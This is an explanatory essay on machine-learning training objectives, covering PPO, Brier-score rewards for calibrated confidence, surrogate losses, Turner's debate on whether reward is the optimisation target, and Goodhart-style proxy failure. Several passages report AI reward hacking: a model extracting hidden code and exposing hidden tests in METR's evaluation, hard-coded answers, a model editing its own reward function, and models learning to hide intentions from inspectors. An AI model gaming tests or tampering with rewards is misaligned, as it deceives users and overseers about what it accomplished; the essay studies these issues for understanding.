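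Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm for training language models on rewards in the early 2020s, has a "surrogate objective" that is a local approximation to the expected reward, whereas a surrogate such as hinge loss is a different loss from the error count. PPO reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model. For each answer, it multiplies a measure of how much better than expected the answer did by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. At the old weights, this product has the same gradient as the expected reward. Because the approximation can become poor as the model moves away from those weights, PPO gives no credit for increasing the ratio beyond a limit, such as 1.2. With that limit, raising the probability of an answer that started at 10% brings no further gain above 12% until the program has collected new answers.

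The reward may still be a stand-in. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to maximise the output of a reward model they had trained on the logistic loss. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In their main version they also added the log likelihood of ordinary text, because without it the model became worse at some standard language tasks.

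### A scoring rule inside the reward

A right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. It then equals p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

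Log loss wouldn't work here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. A model that honestly reported its chance p of being right would have an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn exactly 0, so a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would have a higher expected reward if it gave a wrong answer instead.

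This reward is closely related to the grading that Kalai and colleagues propose. If their points are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, a right answer earns an average of q − q²/2 over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and a wrong one loses an average of q²/2. These are half of Damani and colleagues' rewards. Adding the Brier score therefore amounts to training for users with every possible threshold at once.

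They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set in which an answer usually depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table includes the calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

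| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other data sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On the other data sets, training with the right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration, which supports the claim that such grading encourages overconfidence. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the new reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged.

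Damani and colleagues got part of the gain without changing the reward. They trained a second model to judge the first one's answers, which reduced the error on HotpotQA to 0.07 but worked less well on other data sets. Prompting the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The new method's error on unfamiliar data is still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

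### When the check accepts the wrong thing

Cortes and Vapnik had a good reason not to minimise the number of mistakes directly, since that would have meant solving an NP-complete problem. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests can't give that reason when the model passes in an unwanted way, because training optimised for passing. The developer still has a practical reason to use tests, which is that the real goal is hard to measure. A computer has to check an enormous number of answers, and it can check whether a program passes its tests much more easily than whether the program does what the user asked for.

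In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). The measure it used, the 50% time horizon, is the time people would need for tasks that the system completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests.

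| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The estimates come from the same model and largely the same attempts, so most of the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from the definition of success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Its post shows that a model can satisfy a check far more often than it solves the task. The post doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model, so readers can't tell from it whether a faulty reward taught the model to cheat.

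If a developer used such a check as a reward, the policy gradient would raise the probability of any answer that passed. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks honestly, while an exploit passes the tests 90% of the time. If an inspector catches 30% of the exploits and marks them as failures, the exploit still succeeds 63% of the time. The inspector would have to catch more than 56% of them for honest work to earn a higher average reward. Penalizing caught exploits more heavily than ordinary failures would lower that threshold, just as a larger penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing.

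Inspectors can read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, but the reasoning may become less useful as evidence if the reward depends on it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

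## Were the objectives meant to state what users want?

Some researchers treat a training objective, such as hinge loss or a reward for passing tests, as the statement of a goal, while others treat it as a tool for shaping the model. People may also express what they want in the labels, the tests and the decision to use the model.

### The loss as a goal

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that most work on AI follows a "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and build a machine to optimise it. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of the book, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, maximise reward; control theorists minimise a cost; economists design policies to maximise utility, welfare or profit; and statisticians minimise expected loss. Under the standard model, a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve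 its objective, whatever that is. The danger is that a machine will pursue a wrong objective as persistently as a right one. Russell's example is social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable.

The related concept of outer alignment comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Hubinger and colleagues (2019), a paper in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A loss is outer-aligned if it matches the designer's intended goal. If a trained system pursues a goal of its own, whether that goal matches the loss is a separate question, called inner alignment. Hubinger later defined the outer problem as finding a loss such that a model that optimised for it would be desirable, a definition Alex Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

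Anyone who reads a loss as a goal in this way assumes that the designer wrote it to state what they wanted and that the trained system in effect pursues it, so that any gap between the loss and what the designer wanted appears in the system's behaviour.

Some losses do express a purpose. The clinic's costs of 10 and 1 are a loss in Russell's sense because they record how bad each mistake is. Hinge loss, the clinic's surrogate, doesn't measure this, because it grows with the size of a wrong score while the harm to the patient stays the same. Statisticians call both of them losses, so Russell's list is right about the clinic's costs but misleading about the surrogate.

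Whether a trained system pursues its loss depends on the system. The clinic's linear model multiplies measurements by weights and adds up the results, and nothing computes the hinge loss after training. The model also learned from stored records, so it could not have lowered its loss by changing the patients. But if a company trains a recommender system on the clicks that follow its own recommendations, changing the users can bring more clicks. Training may then favour a system that changes them, whether or not anything inside it represents clicks as a goal. Shah agrees with much of the book but objects that it gives the impression that the right objective would be enough. A learned system may also fail to adopt the objective it was trained on.

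A trained model's behaviour often reveals a gap between the loss and what people want. Minimising hinge loss on the ten patients with one outlier gave a linear rule that mislabelled nine of them, although another rule would have mislabelled only one. This would have happened whatever the designer meant by the loss, so it is not evidence that anybody wanted a low hinge loss for its own sake.

### The loss as a tool

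Turner set out the opposing view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which concerns systems trained by policy gradients. If somebody rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may never have computed anything about the reward itself, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to learn to seek reward. Training also favours any behaviour that coincides with the reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that heads for red objects earns as much reward as one that heads for bins.

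The policy gradient formula supports this account of the mechanism, because the reward for an answer only multiplies the update that makes the answer more likely. But the formula doesn't show what the resulting network will seek.

In an essay on inner and outer alignment, Turner extends the argument to losses. Turner compares the loss to a chisel and the trained model to a statue, which the chisel doesn't have to resemble. The essay also quotes Richard Ngo, who calls the objective function the most powerful of a developer's tools, which also include the network's architecture and training environment.

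Engineers sometimes choose a loss for how well it trains a model, not just for the goal it expresses. For a model that outputs probabilities, squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest at the true probability, but some engineers preferred cross-entropy because training on it corrects a confident wrong answer much faster.

Turner also asks what it could mean for a loss to be "aligned" with a goal such as writing good novels, and lists three possible meanings. In classification, whether a loss is aligned with a goal has a definite answer under each meaning. The table gives these answers for hinge loss and the goal of making few mistakes.

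| What "aligned" might mean | In general | For the ten patients and a linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| A low loss is possible only if the system has met the goal | True, because the error rate is never above the hinge risk | True but of little use: an error rate of 0.9 is below a hinge risk of 0.945 |
| In an idealised version of the problem, the lowest loss meets the goal | True with unlimited data and a class that contains every function | The idealisation does not hold |
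| Training on the loss produces a system that meets the goal | Depends on the data, the model class and the algorithm | False: the rule makes nine mistakes |

Turner thinks talking about aligned losses encourages bad habits of thought at best, and would rather discuss how the trained system should think and why a given loss would produce that thinking. The table supports Turner's call for precision, since one loss can be aligned in two senses but not the third. It gives less reason to abandon the idea of an aligned loss, because each of the three statements helps someone who has to choose a loss.

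In a discussion of Turner's argument, one reader offered tic-tac-toe as a case in which a reward does capture what its designer wants. The designer wants X to win in as few turns as possible, and the reward is +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins and 0 otherwise. But X's total reward is +1 whether it wins on its third move or its fifth, so the reward captures the preference for speed only if later rewards are also discounted. If each of X's moves reduced the value of a later win by 10%, a win on the third move would be worth 0.81 and one on the fifth 0.66.

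### Whether training selects for reward

The most direct reply to Turner is that training selects for low loss or high reward. In the comments on the 2022 post, Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward if it chooses actions because they should lead to reward than if it tries to complete the task. He therefore expects that, over time, gradient descent will favour systems that choose actions for that reason.

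Turner's post had anticipated part of this with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but that isn't what people mainly want, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that seeks it. Christiano considered the analogy weak evidence about reward training, because the human brain does much more than learn from reward.

Steve Byrnes thought that what a system ends up wanting could depend on early training. If completing the task and receiving the reward nearly always coincide at first, the system might come to want either or both. A system that already wanted to complete the task, and understood its situation, might then avoid trying the actions that would teach it to want reward. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two differ only in rare situations, such as when the system seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if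 they always differ slightly, as they do when people rate the answers. If careful work earned an average rating of 7.0 and guessing what the rater likes earned 7.1, training would keep favoring the guessing.

Other replies questioned how new the point was. Ngo said he had changed his mind in a similar way earlier, but thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake. Chris van Merwijk, who worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, said the paper's account of how a system might deceive its training process already relied on the idea that training reinforces existing computations. He considered whether to call a reward an "objective" a question of terminology.

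The dispute matters less in practice than its tone suggests. Another reply pointed out that gradient descent tends to correct behaviour that has a high loss, so developers need to know whether bad behaviour has a high loss. A designer who replaced a reward for doing the task with a reward that is sometimes given for failure too would only make things worse. Some participants would call this a failure of outer alignment and others would just say the system was rewarded for a bad action, but they agree it's a fault.

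How well each view predicts the trained model depends on the model class. For a linear rule and a convex loss, training reaches the minimum, so the location of the minimum is enough to predict the model, and Turner's description of the loss as a chisel adds nothing. For a network that can fit every training label, many models have a loss near zero. The order and size of the updates then help determine which one results, as with the drift towards a wide gap between classes that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved for separable data. Turner's description is more useful for such networks, but a developer can't predict the model from it alone.

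By 2025, language models were often passing tests by unintended means, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted him. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he distinguishes two meanings of "reward hacking". A system that finds an unintended way to satisfy a test is exploiting the specification. A system that values the reward signal itself would, for example, overwrite the stored reward, and would choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. Turner counts almost all the observed cases as the first kind. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to modify Claude's own reward function, and reports that Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

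He also withdraws one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a system wouldn't know about rewards early in training, so training could hardly reinforce thoughts about them. But a language model has already read about rewards before reward training starts. He now considers a reward-seeking system more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce one spontaneously.

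One commenter described OpenAI's model o3 as wanting, in a weak sense, to "solve the task", but with an idea of the task that was closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Another doubted that the difference between wanting to solve the task and wanting reward itself matters, except in the rare cases where a system could overwrite its reward. The difference hardly matters to a user whose program contains hard-coded answers. It matters more to a developer, because a better test can remove an exploit but gives less protection against a system that would interfere with any test.

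### Labels, tests and the decision to use a model

People may also express their values in the labels, so that the loss itself reflects little of them. Suppose the clinic's doctors stop labelling past patients "ill" or "healthy" and instead label each record "treat" or "send home", according to which does less expected harm. Every patient in the 20% group would then have the label +1. A model trained on these labels with the same hinge loss would treat the group, and the clinic's costs would fall from 550 to 310 per 1,000 patients. In the discussion of Turner's argument, one participant remarked that people who want an aligned loss function are usually thinking of the labels rather than of replacing cross-entropy with another formula.

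Developers can also give test results priority over the loss. Ouyang and colleagues kept training their model after its loss on held-out answers had stopped improving, because people's ratings of its answers were still going up. Developers can override both the loss and the tests when they decide how a model will be used. Google, for example, stopped its photo app from using one label, whatever probability the model gave it. In each case, the developers expressed what they wanted without changing the loss.

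This view assumes that training passes on what the labels contain, but a surrogate can prevent that. The ten patients with one outlier all had correct labels, and every convex, classification-calibrated loss still gave a linear rule with a negative weight. If the clinic trained ten such rules on ten such losses and counted their mistakes, it would find that all ten were bad. Testing would not give it a good rule, because it could only choose among the rules it had trained.

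A test also measures only what someone thought to measure. The clinic that compared average outputs in two districts would have approved a model that offered check-ups to 60% of patients in one district and none in the other. When a developer trains a language model directly on the reward for passing tests, the tests become the training objective, so the developer no longer has two separate places to state what they want.

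### Two teams with the same classifier

Suppose two teams receive the same records of 2,000 patients, each of whom had one blood test. Of the 1,000 with a positive result, 731 were ill, and of the 1,000 with a negative result, 269 were ill. Each team's model has one weight and a constant term, so it can give each group its own score.

One team trains on hinge loss, for which the best scores are 1 for the positive group and −1 for the negative group. The other trains on cross-entropy, for which the best score is the logarithm of the odds. This is log(731/269) = 1.00 for the positive group and −1.00 for the negative group, so the two teams have the same model to two decimal places.

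Both teams may have wanted few mistakes and used the loss they were taught. The second team may instead have wanted probabilities. It can read a score of −1 as a 27% chance of illness, and with the clinic's costs it would treat the negative group as well. The first team can't read its score that way, because the best score under hinge loss would still have been −1 if only 2% of the negative group had been ill. Under cross-entropy, it would have been −3.89.

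The model would therefore have responded differently to other data under each loss, so the teams may draw different conclusions from a score. Neither team can see this difference by inspecting its model. Someone who reads losses as goals could reply that the teams had different goals that happened to coincide on these patients. That is consistent, but the evidence for it would have to come from the teams.

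A weather service that wants accurate probabilities and a clinic that wants few wrong labels can train their models with the same code, using cross-entropy as the loss. Cross-entropy measures what the weather service wants, while the clinic uses it as a surrogate for the number of wrong labels.

### A network that memorises its patients

Suppose the clinic's records are so detailed that no two are alike, and a network stores the records of all 1,000 training patients. For a stored record, it returns a score of 1 if the patient was ill and −1 if the patient was healthy. For any other record, it returns −1. Its training loss is zero under both hinge loss and zero-one loss, so no model can have a lower training loss.

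This network sends every new patient home, so it misses 144 illnesses per 1,000 patients, at a cost of 1,440, compared with 550 for the Bayes classifier. Nobody would want such a network, yet the clinic should be very pleased with it if the loss in the code fully stated what the clinic wanted.

The clinic presumably wanted a low expected loss on new patients, and the training loss was only an estimate of it. This explains what is wrong with the network. Its hinge risk is 0.288, because every ill patient has a loss of 2, while the lowest possible is 0.128.

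But accepting this answer means giving up part of the original claim, because the quantity that the program minimises is no longer the goal. The new goal depends on which patients will come, which isn't in the formula. Somebody has to decide whether that means last year's patients, next winter's or those of another town.

Expected surrogate loss is also not always what people want. In the earlier example, further training of the overconfident network reduced its mistakes on new patients but raised its cross-entropy on them. A clinic that used only the predicted labels, and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad, would choose the later network. Taking expected loss as the goal addresses memorisation, but the surrogate gap and the cost gap remain.

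Alignment researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to define outer alignment. Under one proposal, a loss is outer-aligned if every model with the lowest possible loss on all the inputs it ever receives does what people intend. Those inputs include the ones received after training, so the clinic's network would fail. But critics noted that the set of inputs is still finite, so a table with the right answer to each would have a perfect loss. If such a table never counted as doing what people intend, no loss could be outer-aligned.

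This objection seems weaker than it sounds when applied to a classifier. A table that gave the right label to every patient, past and future, would be exactly what the clinic needs. The memorising network falls short because its perfect record covers only patients who have already been treated, which is no evidence of how well it would label anyone else.

In *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, the person who proposed a definition of this type agrees that it is relative to a model class. The definition uses the class of all functions, which they call "obviously too large" but convenient because it is fully general. The consistency theorem for classification also assumes the class of all functions, so its guarantee may not hold when a clinic uses only linear rules.

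### Surrogates and proxies that fail

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A university department that counts publications may improve its research at first, but later publish many variations of the same paper. A surrogate loss is also a stand-in that people optimise, so we might expect it to fail in the same way.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Sven Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model of this failure. The model represents the state of the world as a list of n features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility increases with every feature, while the proxy increases with some and does not depend on the rest. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources.

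Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest value in that state. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so the state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

One of Neth's examples has two features, x and y. At the clinic, x could be the speed of diagnosis and y the care that doctors take to explain it. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget limits 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best state is x = y = 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. If the clinic measures only speed, it ends up at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. If it started at x = y = 3, its utility would fall from 6 to 4.25.

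Minimising an omitted feature isn't necessarily harmful, so the argument needs a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, compactness, requires that, for any level of utility, the states that reach it within the budget form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lowest values of the features. They prove that, under this condition, optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

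Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because features may not be able to fall that far. The example satisfies compactness, but a clinic that starts at x = y = 2 goes from a utility of 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy has helped. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

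Neth proposes a different condition, actual balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its lowest value and every possible state with that feature at its lowest value is worse than the present one. The clinic that starts at x = y = 3 meets this condition, because no state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25, but the clinic that starts at x = y = 2 does not. When the condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. He acknowledges that the result does not show how soon the damage begins.

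Hinge loss is not a proxy of this kind, because it includes more information than its target rather than less. The zero-one loss depends only on the sign of the margin, while hinge loss also depends on its size. The error rate is closer to an ordinary proxy. It fits a type that Neth mentions outside the main model, which adds up the right features without their proper weights. The clinic gives a missed illness 10 times the weight of a false alarm, but the error rate weights them equally.

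The reasons for the substitution also differ. Neth's examples use proxies mainly because the real aim is hard to measure. A clinic uses a surrogate because its error rate is hard to minimise, though it can easily measure that rate by counting mistakes on patients it kept out of training. From that count, the clinic can find out whether the surrogate has failed. Neth's most practical suggestion for other proxies is to stop optimising once things get worse, which requires at least a sense of whether the true aim is being met, and the clinic can get this from the same count.

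The other difference is that surrogate losses have a consistency theorem. In Neth's model, damage is certain only when the proxy reaches its maximum. Under the theorem, minimizing a classification-calibrated surrogate also minimizes the target error, provided that data are unlimited and every function is available. Even before the surrogate reaches its minimum, its excess risk limits the excess error.

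It does not promise steady improvement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward. They show that such proxies are usually unavailable, even when the proxy just leaves out some terms or ignores fine distinctions. Applied to losses, their standard is stricter than consistency, and hinge loss doesn't meet it. Here are three models for the clinic's groups:

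| Scores for the 2%, 20% and 90% groups | Hinge risk | Error rate | Clinic's cost per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.4% | 550 |
| −1, 0.01, 1 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 310 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 0.128 | 6.4% | 550 |

Going from the first model to the second cuts the hinge risk by three quarters but almost triples the error rate. Only the last step, to the lowest possible hinge risk, brings the error rate back down. A developer who stopped in between could end up with a higher error rate than at the start, though the theorem limits the increase. The second model's excess error is 0.12, just below its excess hinge risk of 0.121.

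In the last column, the clinic's cost is lowest for the model with the most mistakes, and minimising the surrogate completely raises it again. The theorem connects hinge loss with the error rate, but no theorem connects the error rate with what the clinic cares about unless somebody has built the costs into the target. The guarantee also depends on the model class and on patients not changing their behaviour in response to the model. If patients learned which symptoms got them treated and reported those, the clinic would have an ordinary Goodhart problem, whichever surrogate it used.

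### What the inventors' reasons can show

Several inventors of these losses explained why they chose them. Widrow and Hoff, and later Cortes and Vapnik, said they wanted few errors, then minimised something easier to optimise. Duda, Hart and Stork gave a similar reason in their textbook. AdaBoost, by contrast, had no stated loss until others derived one from its steps.

This is good evidence about these particular losses, because the papers state both the aim and the substitute. The inventors had no obvious reason to claim a difference that didn't exist, since admitting to a substitute makes a method look less direct. They also reported their results as error rates, which is consistent with their stated aim.

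Baum and Wilczek gave two kinds of reason for using cross-entropy. They wanted a network's outputs to be probabilities, and the log likelihood comes close to stating that aim. They also expected it to make training more efficient.

Published reasons are limited evidence of why people use a loss. Authors choose what to tell other researchers, and their actual choice of loss may have owed more to habit or to what worked. Most people who train models today also did not invent their loss, so the inventor's reasons may not be theirs. Hui and Belkin found the reasons for cross-entropy's dominance unclear even in 2020, which suggests that many engineers use it because others do. These engineers may have no view on whether it states a goal.

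The stated aims also don't address what users want. Neither Widrow and Hoff nor Cortes and Vapnik ask whether every error does the same harm. The reasons they give show that the surrogate was not their final aim, but not that a clinic or a postal service would have chosen the error rate after considering the consequences of different errors.

Other researchers did design their objectives for a specific purpose, Ho and Wookey to reflect real-world costs and Damani and colleagues to encourage calibrated confidence. Elmachtoub and Grigas's paper uses both a loss that measures what the user wants and a convex surrogate that makes the optimisation tractable.
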